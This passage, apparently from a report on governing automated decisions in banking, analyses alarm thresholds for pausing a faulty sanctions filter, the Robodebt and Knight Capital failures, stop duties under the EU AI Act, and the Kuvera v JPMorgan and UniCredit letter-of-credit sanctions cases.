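Fixing the threshold for a pause in advance matters because the people who could order one usually have reasons to postpone it. They will have to explain the resulting backlog, while the harm from carrying on falls on people they don't know. Limiting the scope of a pause helps for the same reason. Managers may switch off a single rule on suspicion, but they will wait for overwhelming evidence if their only option is to shut down all payments.

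### Which signals to watch

No single signal detects every fault.

| Signal | Fault it can reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned appeals | A wrong rule that runs exactly as coded | Weeks | Payments that should have been stopped |
| Sudden change in the number of holds | A bad update or a broken data feed | Minutes to hours | A fault that was there from the start |
| Failed replays | An unrecorded change to the software or its settings | At the next replay | A wrong rule applied consistently |
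| Stale sanctions list | A failed update | Hours | Mistakes in the list itself |
| Random checks of decisions | Wrong holds and wrong releases | Days to weeks | Rare errors |

The chance that random checks find an error depends on the error rate and the number of decisions checked. If 1% of decisions are wrong and staff check 50 a day, they have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of seeing at least one error on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. If only 0.1% are wrong, the five-day chance falls to 22%. Payments involving sanctioned parties are rarer still, so a random sample of released payments will almost never include one. The bank can instead put invented payments with listed names through the filter, as the FCA did when it tested firms, and pause if the filter misses them.

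A stale list is the easiest fault to detect, because software only has to compare the date of the bank's copy with the date of the latest official one.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

The number of holds overturned on appeal varies by chance. If reviewers overturn an average of ten a week and the cases are independent, they will overturn 16 or more in about one week in 20. An alarm set at 16 would sound two or three times a year even if nothing was wrong. Setting it much higher would reduce these false alarms but miss a moderate rise that lasted for months.

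A *cumulative-sum* alarm, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence from week to week. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Suppose the bank wants to notice if overturned holds rise from 10 a week to 20. Each week it calculates

new total = old total + this week's overturned holds − 14.4,

and resets the total to zero if the result is negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 25.

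The number 14.4 is (20 − 10) / ln(20/10), the weekly count that would be equally likely whether the average is 10 or 20. A count above it is evidence of a fault, and a count below it is evidence against one. In normal weeks the bank adds about 10 and subtracts 14.4, so the total stays near zero. After the rise, the total grows by 20 − 14.4 = 5.6 a week and reaches 25 in about 4.5 weeks. By then reviewers have overturned about 45 more holds than usual.

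If appeals take time, the fault began earlier than that. With four weeks between a hold and the decision on its appeal, the filter has been wrong for about 8.5 weeks when the alarm sounds. By then it has made about 85 extra holds that appeals have overturned or will overturn, including about 40 that reviewers have not reached. If only one in ten wrongly held parties appeals, and all who appeal win, the fault has harmed about 850 parties.

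| Alarm threshold | Time to decide an appeal | Weeks from fault to alarm | Extra overturned holds | Parties wrongly held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 weeks | 8.5 | 85 | 850 |
| 10 | 4 weeks | 5.8 | 58 | 580 |
| 25 | 1 week | 5.5 | 55 | 550 |
| 10 | 1 week | 2.8 | 28 | 280 |

Faster appeals therefore protect people who never appeal. A lower threshold does too, and in theory it should still cause few false alarms. If the weekly counts varied like independent events around an average of 10, a threshold of 10 would cause a false alarm less than once in 19 years on average, and a threshold of 25 would almost never cause one.

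Real counts are less orderly. One new entry on a sanctions list can cause dozens of related holds, and 25 overturned holds in a single week would set off the more sensitive alarm. The bank can reduce this problem by counting related holds as one event. It should also allow for changes in the number of payments and in the reviewers' pace, because Tan may overturn 20 holds in a week by clearing a backlog. If she is too busy to overturn any, the alarm will not go off even if the filter is wrongly holding many payments.

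### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for four years while people overturned its decisions on appeal. Australian social security payments depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the income recipients declared with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment, which was often given as a whole year. It then treated the fortnightly average as the recipient's actual income.

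A hypothetical shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly declares no income. If her employer's report covers the whole year, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The software counts this as undeclared income for the fortnights she was on benefits, and raises a debt she doesn't owe.

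Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview of the scheme. Government staff had matched the same data for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for a person to review. After a limited trial, the online system began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Pilots had already shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, and the system could raise a debt against the rest by averaging their earnings, with a 10% penalty.

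In late 2014, lawyers at one of the two departments that ran the scheme warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. By January 2017 the press was reporting many debts that were plainly wrong. The Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it. Officials gave a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

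Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by a federal judge, reports that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging income in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. In about 114 others it accepted averaging in the circumstances. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, ruled that the method itself was unlawful. The government's lawyers found no grounds to challenge that ruling. Officials recalculated the debts in such cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. They could have settled the disagreement by appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, but never did. In 2018, one recommendation against appealing warned that an appeal would expose averaging to public scrutiny and might undermine the whole scheme.

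The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so people who appealed later couldn't use earlier wins to support their cases. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling on averaging. As The New Daily (2023) reports, she said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions per employee. Even if the staff were too busy to read them all, someone could have recorded the reason for each loss and counted how often it was averaging.

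A trigger based on the share of all debts overturned would also have failed, because so few people appealed. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 1,000 people against whom the government raised debts by averaging. The share of appeals that the government lost for the same reason would have been much more informative. Carney's ruling was serious enough by itself to justify an urgent decision on whether to continue.

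The law already required the responsible department to have due regard to such rulings, but nothing happened when officials ignored them. A stronger rule would set a default, for example that the department must stop using a method the tribunal finds unlawful unless it appeals within 28 days.

Another warning came in August 2018, when an outside law firm sent draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Nobody acted on it or asked for a final version. In March 2019 government lawyers said that Madeleine Masterton, who had gone to the Federal Court, had a "very good" chance of winning, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 the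 minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Kyrou dates the scheme's final termination to June 2020.

Even then, it was unclear whose job it was to stop it. Renee Leon, the department's former head, told the Royal Commission that she had been forced to end averaging because the government delayed a decision. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports that the minister, Stuart Robert, denied her claim that he had dismissed the legal advice. He said he had taken it to the prime minister within hours.

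Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. Stopping it then would have spared up to three-quarters of the 433,000 people, or slightly fewer once those from the earlier pilots are counted. If the scheme ran at a steady rate after that, which is a rough assumption, each month of delay affected nearly 10,000 more people, and the 15 months between the law firm's draft advice and the minister's announcement affected almost 150,000.

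The government announced Robodebt refunds in 2020, and a first class action settlement added A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that was unavailable for the first settlement. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average is A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Money cannot repair some of the harm, and the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

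Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's president must tell ministers about systemic problems and publish decisions that contain significant legal conclusions. Kyrou would like to think that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. This is plausible, since secrecy had helped officials to ignore the rulings. But none of the mechanisms in the speech suspends a scheme while officials or judges consider the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, which would pause only that case. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. None of its 57 recommendations sets a condition under which an automated scheme must stop.

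### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital had no procedure for stopping its faulty software on 1 August 2012, although everyone there had a reason to stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician missed one of the eight servers on which Knight was installing new code. The servers sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, and the missed server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting that now activated the new code still activated the old program on that server, and the old program no longer detected when it had filled an order.

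When the market opened at 9:30, that server responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of orders. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had several warning signs. From about 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named an error in the old program, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing as the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

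Technicians then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers then ran the old program too, and the losses grew faster. The SEC concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It also pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the servers with the orders entering them. Software could have made that comparison and cut the connection within seconds.

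The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The firm's own loss was nearly 40 times larger, so it had good reason to install a better stop. Robodebt, by contrast, first harmed people with little money or influence. An institution has even less reason to prepare for its mistakes when other people bear the harm, which is an argument for requiring pause triggers by law.

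### Stopping before a payment is final

A stop is much more useful before a decision takes effect than afterwards. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, build this into a model of a bank that lets an AI system assess payments. The bank makes a separate check at *commitment*, the moment when it accepts the payment internally and books it. If it relies on a person to monitor the system and intervene, the model requires that

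detection time + notification time + assessment time + stopping time ≤ time left before commitment.

Suppose the coffee bank's software takes two minutes to detect a fault and three more to alert the duty officer, who needs ten minutes to assess it and one to stop the system, for a total of 16 minutes. The officer can stop a payment that the bank will commit at the end of the day, but an instant euro payment is complete within ten seconds, so the bank would need an automatic stop for those.

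A stop must also reach payments that have already passed a check. If the filter clears a payment at 10:42 and the bank withdraws the filter's authority at 10:50, an attempt to commit the payment at 11:00 should fail. Kurz and colleagues simulated 144 such sequences. In 123 of them, the payment should not have gone through. A version that relied on the earlier check released 23 of those 123 payments, while versions that checked again at commitment released none. Kurz and colleagues wrote the rules and invented the cases, so the result confirms the logic of the design but can't show how often real banks make this mistake.

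A payment that fails the check stays on hold. In the model, each hold has a responsible person, a deadline for review and a deadline for telling the customer what is happening. If a deadline passes, the case moves to someone else but the payment stays on hold. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that without these duties the bank could meet every safety condition by holding all payments forever. They leave the question of whether staff can meet the deadlines to later work.

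The bank can still stop a payment after commitment, until it sends the payment instruction to the other bank. It should decide in advance whether a pause also stops instructions waiting to be sent. Once it has sent an instruction, it can only ask for the money back.

### The duty to stop in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act similarly distinguishes between one case and the whole system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

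Under Article 26(5), organisations that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

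These articles would have given Robodebt's critics something to cite, since the officials clearly had reason to think that averaging violated people's rights. But the organisation that runs the system also judges whether there is enough reason to suspend it. The Act sets no threshold and doesn't say how quickly an organisation must detect a fault. It also doesn't define a safe state, which is hard to do for a sanctions filter, though the Act's duties don't cover one.

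### False alarms

A pause has a cost even when the alarm is right. Suppose that switching off the rule for similar ship names, and having analysts check ships by hand, delays 200 payments. If the rule is faulty, leaving it on would cause 5,000 wrongful holds before anyone found the fault by other means. Treating each delay as equally harmful, the pause is worthwhile if

probability of a real fault × 5,000 > 200,

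which means a probability above 4%. The bank could therefore accept more than 20 false alarms for each real one. In practice it should aim for far fewer, because staff who have seen 20 false alarms will be slow to respond to the next, or will ask someone to disable it.

Stock exchanges limit the harm from false alarms by keeping most pauses short. Trading halted across the market on four days in March 2020, according to TD Ameritrade. Share prices were falling because of the pandemic, and the exchanges had no software fault to repair. Each halt lasted 15 minutes. The exchanges don't need to know whether a fall has a good reason before they act, because a brief pause does limited damage either way.

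The exchanges can also pause trading in a single share. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell 9% in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered. The following month regulators approved a trial of these pauses, and in 2012 they approved a more refined version (the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains both). The current rule sets a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses while the rest of the market continues.

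A badly chosen threshold for pausing can cause harm. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt for a 5% fall in share prices and a closure for the rest of the day for a 7% fall. The gap was so small that traders who saw the first halt had reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

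Banks face a different risk of manipulation. If a sanctioned shipowner knew that a wave of successful appeals would switch off the check on ship names, the owner could arrange many harmless payments that the filter was bound to stop, then appeal to trigger the pause. The bank can keep the threshold for a pause secret, but it also needs a backup check that runs during the pause.

### What a paused filter should do

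The bank in the earlier example screens 100,000 names in a day, of which 20 are true matches. The table compares one day of normal operation with three ways to run the bank while the filter is off. Half of the sanctioned names are assumed to appear exactly as they do on the list.

| Policy for one day | Innocent names held | Sanctioned names let through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter works normally | About 2,000 | 1 |
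| Release everything | 0 | 20 |
| Hold everything | 99,980 | 0 |
| Hold exact matches only | Very few | 10 |

The main argument for holding everything is that a bank can undo a hold more easily than a payment to a sanctioned party. But the bank would hold up nearly 5,000 innocent names for each sanctioned one. Some delays also have effects that can't be undone, such as making a company miss its payroll or a bank miss the five-day limit under a letter of credit.

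For a pause of an hour or two, the bank can reasonably hold every payment, since many would not have left by then anyway. For a longer pause, it needs to hold some payments and release others. It could hold exact matches and all payments that involve high-risk countries or goods, compare IMO numbers where the documents include them, and release the rest. When the filter works again, the bank can screen the released payments and report any it should have stopped.

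All this assumes that the filter has failed completely or is missing true matches. If it is stopping too many innocent payments instead, the bank can switch off the faulty rule or return to the previous version. At Knight, however, removing the new code activated something worse, so a bank should regularly test that the old version still runs and can load the current sanctions list.

The choice is easier in other systems. When officials doubted that Robodebt's debts were real, the safe option was to stop collecting them. The government could have recovered any genuine debts later, whereas recipients were going without food. A trading firm can stop sending orders. The institution should choose the option whose errors are easier to reverse, and give more weight to errors that fall on people who can't bear them.

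### Restarting and repairing

The person who authorises the restart should not be the one under most pressure from the backlog. Before authorising it, they should know what caused the fault and have seen the corrected filter handle both the cases it previously got wrong and a set of listed names. The bank can then restart with a small share of its payments, as it would with any new version.

The delay continues after the restart. Suppose 2,000 alerts arrive each day and the analysts can clear 2,200. If a pause stops their work for one day, they restart with a backlog of 2,000 alerts and reduce it by 200 a day, so they need ten days to catch up. The bank should bring in more analysts before it restarts, or deal first with payments that have a deadline.

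It also has to correct the decisions that the faulty version made. The Australian government announced its refunds about six months after it stopped averaging, and many people had been paying off false debts for years. In the CUSUM example, about 85 of the 850 wrongly held parties appeal. The bank can find the other 765 by searching its decision records for holds that the same filter version placed under the same rule, and review them without waiting for complaints.

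## A refused letter of credit: Kuvera v JPMorgan

*Kuvera v JPMorgan* was a real dispute over a cargo of coal. JPMorgan had the right ship but could not prove who owned it, whereas the bank in the coffee example stopped a payment because it confused two ships. JPMorgan had put the ship on a private list in 2015. In 2019 its screening, which was not an AI system, found the ship on that list, and staff then decided not to pay.

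### The coal sale

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Kuvera Resources Pte Ltd v JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2023). In July 2019 an Indonesian company agreed to sell coal to Oilboy DMCC, a buyer in the United Arab Emirates. Kuvera Resources, a Singapore coal trader, advanced the seller the money to buy the coal. In return, it was to receive the buyer's payment under two letters of credit from Bank Alfalah in Dubai. JPMorgan confirmed both in September, so JPMorgan itself had to pay Kuvera if Kuvera presented complying documents.

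Each confirmation contained a *sanctions clause*, a term that excuses a bank from paying when sanctions apply. JPMorgan's clause covered any country, entity, vessel or individual "listed in or otherwise subject to any applicable restriction", which mainly meant US sanctions. Kuvera had not negotiated this wording and didn't know at the time which ship would carry the coal.

On about 28 November, Kuvera presented documents for $2,422,111, and both sides later agreed that the documents complied. JPMorgan's screening found that the ship, the Omnia, was on the bank's "Master List", a private list of companies and ships that the bank itself had connected with sanctions. The Omnia was not on OFAC's public list.

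On 3 December JPMorgan returned the documents. In the court's paraphrase, the bank said the transaction did not comply with sanctions laws "and/or its internal policies", which left open whether the law prohibited the payment. The letters of credit expired on 15 and 16 December.

### The former Lady Mona

Banks have a good reason to keep private lists. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, sanctions can cover a company that isn't on any public list, so somebody has to investigate who owns it.

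JPMorgan added this ship, then called the Lady Mona, in June 2015 with an instruction to reject transactions involving it. Its beneficial, or ultimate, owner was the Ali Samin Group, which had an office in Syria and a Syrian parent company. US rules then prohibited American banks from providing services to Syria, even indirectly. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had proved the ship's connection to Syria for 2015.

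In February 2019 the ship was renamed the Omnia. A shipping database listed its registered owner as Omnia Maritime Limited, a company in Barbados. JPMorgan updated the name on its list in May, and when staff reviewed the entry in August, they found no current information on the beneficial owner. Some websites still associated the ship with a management company that had Syrian links. The bank later told OFAC that this information was "not conclusive" but that it had made a "risk-based decision" to keep the ship on the list.

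An analyst could clear the MARIN STAR in minutes by comparing IMO numbers. In Kuvera, the numbers matched because the Omnia and the Lady Mona were the same ship, but no identification number could show whether its owner had really changed.

### Why the High Court accepted the bank's judgement

Kuvera sued in January 2020, and the High Court dismissed the claim in 2022. The judge held that JPMorgan did not have to prove who owned the ship, only that OFAC would have found the bank in breach if it had paid. The judge concluded this from the ship's new name, the missing ownership information and the lingering links to Syria. It was therefore "rational and contractually justified", the judge said, for the bank to prefer a lawsuit to a sanctions breach.

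The Singapore Judiciary's case summary, *Incorporating and interpreting sanctions clauses in confirmations for letters of credit*, describes this approach as subjective because it let the bank rely on its own assessment. The approach makes practical sense, since OFAC enforces US sanctions and a bank is subject to OFAC's view of the facts. The judge also found, as a separate ground, that the warning signs were enough to prove Syrian ownership.

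### Why the Court of Appeal wanted proof

The Court of Appeal reversed both findings in September 2023. It held that the clause applied only if the ship was actually subject to a restriction, not if it merely might be. Because JPMorgan had made an irrevocable promise to pay, the court read the exception strictly and required the bank to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the Omnia was still Syrian-owned in 2019.

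The court also objected to making payment depend on a guess about OFAC, which the clause did not mention. OFAC need not follow the rules of evidence, and a seller with perfect documents could not know what it would decide. JPMorgan's head of governance and oversight testified that the bank listed a ship if its evidence revealed a "sanctions nexus", without estimating a percentage. She agreed that the bank preferred false positives to false negatives.

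The judges then examined each warning sign. Ships registered in places such as Barbados often have no public information about their beneficial owners, so a blank entry did not show that anyone was hiding something. A 2017 report named Ali Samin, a Cypriot national, as managing director of the company that now managed the ship. But JPMorgan had never put that company on its list, and the report did not prove that Samin still had an interest in it in 2019. The bank had retrieved the report in May 2020, five months after it refused to pay.

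The court decided the case on the burden of proof, without finding that the Omnia was free of Syrian ownership. Neither JPMorgan nor Kuvera had the documents of any sale, but the court held that this did not reduce the bank's burden, because the bank was the one relying on the clause. The weakness of this standard is that an owner who successfully hides a sanctioned interest leaves little evidence, so a bank will sometimes owe money on a ship that really is under sanctions.

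### OFAC's statement

In April 2020 Kuvera asked the court for judgment without a full trial. JPMorgan wrote to OFAC on 6 May, explaining that it might have to pay if it lost the hearing on 17 June. It asked OFAC to confirm that US rules had prohibited the transaction "due to the vessel being owned by Syrian parties". OFAC asked for more information about the ownership, and the bank sent its research, including the admission that it was not conclusive.

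OFAC replied on 12 June that the bank's research indicated the Ali Samin Group owned the ship, and that accepting the documents would have resulted in "an apparent violation". The passage the court reproduced does not mention the bank's doubts or any evidence of OFAC's own.

Kuvera's lawyer argued that the bank had steered OFAC towards this answer. The Court of Appeal did not go that far, but it concluded that JPMorgan was "looking retrospectively to OFAC to justify its decision". The answer therefore has the same weakness as any reason obtained after a complaint. It is better evidence that JPMorgan faced a real risk of enforcement, although OFAC had not begun the formal penalty process.

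### What Kuvera recovered

Kuvera won far less than $2.42 million because the buyer had already paid it about $2.2 million. Kuvera and the buyer had settled six days after Kuvera sued. Under the settlement, Kuvera handed over the documents, and its claim fell to $218,068 plus travel expenses.

The court then deducted $123,344 that Kuvera would have owed the buyer in any case, for problems with the coal's quality and delays in loading. It awarded $98,786.87, made up of an $89,892.91 discount that Kuvera had conceded from a weak position and $8,893.96 in confirmation charges. It added S$11,429.32 for travel and left the legal costs for a later decision. The dollar award was about 4% of the original claim, but a seller whose buyer had gone bankrupt could have lost much more.

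### The refusal threshold

A simple calculation shows why a bank might refuse on weak evidence. Suppose that paying a sanctioned party would cost the bank $20 million, an invented figure, and that wrongly refusing a lawful payment would cost $2.42 million. If *p* is the probability that the payment would breach sanctions, refusing is cheaper when

*p* × 20 > (1 − *p*) × 2.42,

which means when *p* is above 2.42/22.42, or 11%. A civil court asks for more than 50%. At a probability of 30%, for example, paying has an expected cost of $6 million and refusing one of $1.7 million. The bank saves money on average by refusing, even though it should lose if the seller sues.

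The threshold depends heavily on the assumed costs.

| Assumption | Refusing is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| A breach costs $20 million and a wrongful refusal $2.42 million | 11% |
| A breach costs $4.84 million instead | 33% |
| A breach costs $20 million, but the authorities discover only one in ten | 55% |
| A breach costs $20 million and a wrongful refusal $0.1 million | 0.5% |

The second row uses the usual maximum US civil penalty for a single large transaction, which is twice the transaction's value. The $20 million in the first row must therefore include other costs, such as an investigation into the bank's other payments. The last row uses roughly the damages that Kuvera received. Adding $1 million in legal costs would raise the threshold in that row from 0.5% to about 5%.

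The ruling thus gives banks a clear legal standard but only a weak financial reason to follow it. A bank would use the court's 50% threshold only if wrongly paying and wrongly refusing cost it the same amount. Fully compensating sellers, or lowering penalties for banks that had investigated carefully, would bring the bank's threshold closer to the court's.

### Over-compliance

*Over-compliance* means refusing lawful business to avoid any risk of breaching sanctions. Banks have serious reasons for it. US civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalise a bank that did not know it was breaking the rules. PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas paid nearly $1 billion in 2014 over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran and Sudan. That was part of the almost $9 billion it agreed to pay US authorities. The charges for confirming Kuvera's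 letters of credit were less than $9,000, so a $20 million loss would cancel the income from more than 2,200 similar deals.

Easing sanctions does not immediately remove the risk. In June 2026 the US and Iran signed a memorandum that provided for 60-day waivers while they negotiated. According to PYMNTS, a former OFAC adviser told Bloomberg that one-off deals completed within 60 days might work but that traders could struggle to find willing banks. A bank that finances a longer voyage cannot be sure the payment will still be lawful when the ship arrives.

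Syria provides evidence of the harm. The US revoked the orders behind its Syria sanctions programme from 1 July 2025, and in August OFAC removed the regulations that JPMorgan had relied on. In December 2025 the US also repealed the Caesar Act, which had put foreign firms that did business with Syria at risk of sanctions. Writing in *Sanctions Update*, Swick (2026) nevertheless expected financial institutions to keep avoiding the country.

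*Syria's central bank launches reform review with top US consultant* (Maucourant Atallah, 2026) reports that many Syrian banks were still struggling to send and receive money abroad in February 2026. The article attributes foreign banks' slow return to over-compliance and their perception of risk. In November, *Syria’s Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector* (Domat, 2026) still described a cash-based economy.

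Some of this caution is justified. Foreign banks doubt that Syrian banks can meet international standards, and Syria's central bank has hired the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to identify the gaps. The US also still sanctions particular people and groups in the country. These reports show that lawful payments remain difficult, but they do not measure how much trade Syria loses to over-compliance alone.

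### A different answer in London

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch (Respondent) v Celestial Aviation Services Ltd (Appellant)* (2026) is more favourable to cautious banks. Two Irish companies had leased aircraft to Russian airlines and held *standby* letters of credit as security, which pay out if the other side defaults. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the companies ended the leases, but the airlines kept most of the aircraft. The companies demanded $69.3 million from UniCredit's London branch, which had confirmed 12 of these letters, according to Global Trade Review's *Sanctions rules trump bank LC payments, UK Supreme Court holds*. UniCredit waited about six months for a licence and then paid.

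By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only interest and legal costs were in dispute. UK regulations prohibited providing funds "in connection with" arrangements for supplying aircraft to Russia. The companies argued that paying Irish firms for aircraft those firms had already lost could not help Russia. The judges ruled in March 2026 that a factual connection with the leases was enough for the prohibition to apply. They considered the broad wording deliberate, because the licensing authority can permit exceptions and has a fuller view of the public interest than a bank does. UniCredit therefore owed no interest for the time it had waited.

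The court also interpreted section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, although it did not need to in order to decide the case. The section protects anyone who reasonably believes that they are complying with UK sanctions regulations. The court held that it gives a bank a defence to claims for the debt, interest and costs, even if the regulations did not prohibit payment. A mistaken refusal therefore costs the bank almost nothing, which also lowers the refusal threshold. The main restraint is the requirement that the belief be reasonable, which can be hard to apply. The trial judge had found UniCredit's belief unreasonable, but the Supreme Court found it correct.

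Lupton (2026), in *Sanctions and letters of credit*, compares *Kuvera* with the English Court of Appeal's earlier ruling for UniCredit and sees a possible international consensus that a bank needs either a clear legal prohibition or objective proof that a sanctions clause applies to refuse payment. MinterEllison's *Sanctions and documentary letters of credit* (2026), a law firm's comparison that includes the Supreme Court ruling, similarly finds that the English and Singapore courts drew the same boundary. But the boundaries differ because section 44 can excuse a bank in England for a reasonable mistake about UK sanctions, whereas Singapore's court required JPMorgan to be right. JPMorgan could not have used section 44, since it was worried about US sanctions.

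Other English decisions have also favoured banks. HSF Kramer's *Banking Litigation Notes* lists a July 2025 ruling, in a claim by EuroChem, that sanctions on Russia prohibited payment under bonds. Two lawyers told Global Trade Review that the UniCredit judgment arguably weakens the security that standby letters of credit offer. The chairman of a trade finance association said the lesson from the judgment was to "ask for a licence".

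A bank that needs sanctions licences should apply to every relevant authority at the same time. MinterEllison notes that UniCredit could not blame US sanctions for any delay after it received its UK licences, because it had not made reasonable efforts to get a US licence.

### Writing a narrower clause

Singapore's Court of Appeal left open whether JPMorgan's clause was compatible with a confirmed letter of credit, because the bank had not proved that the clause applied. The judges said provisionally that a clause allowing the bank to refuse payment whenever it preferred a lawsuit to a penalty would most likely defeat the purpose of a confirmation. Even their own stricter reading of the clause might defeat that purpose, because Kuvera could not tell in advance whether the clause would apply to the ship. They cited a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that giving a bank discretion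 beyond its legal duties brings the irrevocable nature of a letter of credit into question, but observed that the guidance does not explain where the limit lies.

Lupton recommends precise, objective wording that does not incorporate a bank's internal policies. The parties should also agree who bears the cost of delays for screening and licences. They can choose whether sanctions suspend the duty to pay or end it. In *Mamancochet*, a 2018 English marine insurance case, the High Court decided that a sanctions clause only suspended the insurer's liability. JPMorgan's clause excused both "delay" and "failure to pay", so Kuvera could not tell from it whether to expect the money later.

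A clause limited to names on public lists would be the easiest for a seller to check. But it would not cover unlisted companies that fall under the 50 percent rule, so a US bank could owe money that US law forbids it to pay. A more workable clause could suspend payment only where the law prohibits it, require the bank to state its evidence, and set a deadline for it to apply for a licence.

### What a fuller record would have changed

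The court could reconstruct from JPMorgan's records what the bank had known in 2015 and 2019, but the records did not make clear the limits of what the list entry established. Under Brandes's test, the entry should have stated that nobody had confirmed the beneficial owner since the name change, and that the instruction to reject depended on continued Syrian ownership.

A lawyer who read such an entry on 3 December would have seen that the bank had evidence of a risk but probably not enough to prove its case. The bank could also have told Kuvera exactly what was missing. OFAC might even have kept a prominent warning in its reply. But a better record could not have shown who owned the Omnia, and the bank might still have refused to pay, even knowing that it would probably lose in court.

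### Twelve days for a reviewer

A named reviewer would have had 12 days between the refusal and the first expiry date to ask Kuvera to obtain evidence from the buyer or the shipowner. The Singapore Court of Appeal listed signs of a sham sale that the reviewer could have checked for, such as a close relationship between the old and new owners, or no evidence that the new owner had paid for the ship or taken delivery of it. Convincing sale documents might have persuaded the bank to pay, and signs of a sham would have given it some of the proof it later lacked.

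If the documents had not arrived in time, the reviewer could have proposed extending the letters of credit, with the consent of Kuvera and Bank Alfalah, and asked OFAC for guidance or a licence. An extension would probably have been necessary, since OFAC took more than five weeks to answer JPMorgan's letter in 2020. After the refusal, Kuvera tried and failed to present the documents to other banks. With more time, it might have avoided the discount it gave the buyer.

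The reviewer would also have needed permission to apply the standard in the contract. A reviewer who has to protect the bank from a $20 million loss will uphold the refusal even when the chance of a breach is 11%, however carefully they read the file. The bank could have its lawyers decide whether the clause applies, and have a senior manager sign separately if it prefers to refuse and pay damages. Kuvera would then at least know that the bank was choosing to break its promise.

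### A trigger for the private list

Pausing the whole Master List would have been a poor remedy. It would have released payments connected with ships that really were under sanctions, and one disputed entry is weak evidence that the rest are wrong. Removing a ship automatically when its name changes would be worse, because sanctioned owners could then escape the list by renaming their ships.

A narrower trigger could have suspended the instruction to reject, without releasing any money, as soon as the registered owner changed. The next payment would then have gone to an investigator. Staff reviewed the entry in August 2019, six months after the ship's change of name, but kept it on the list even though the evidence was inconclusive. A trigger that only ordered another review under the same low standard would have produced the same result. The trigger would have made a difference only if it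 required new evidence of Syrian ownership before the bank could reject a payment outright.

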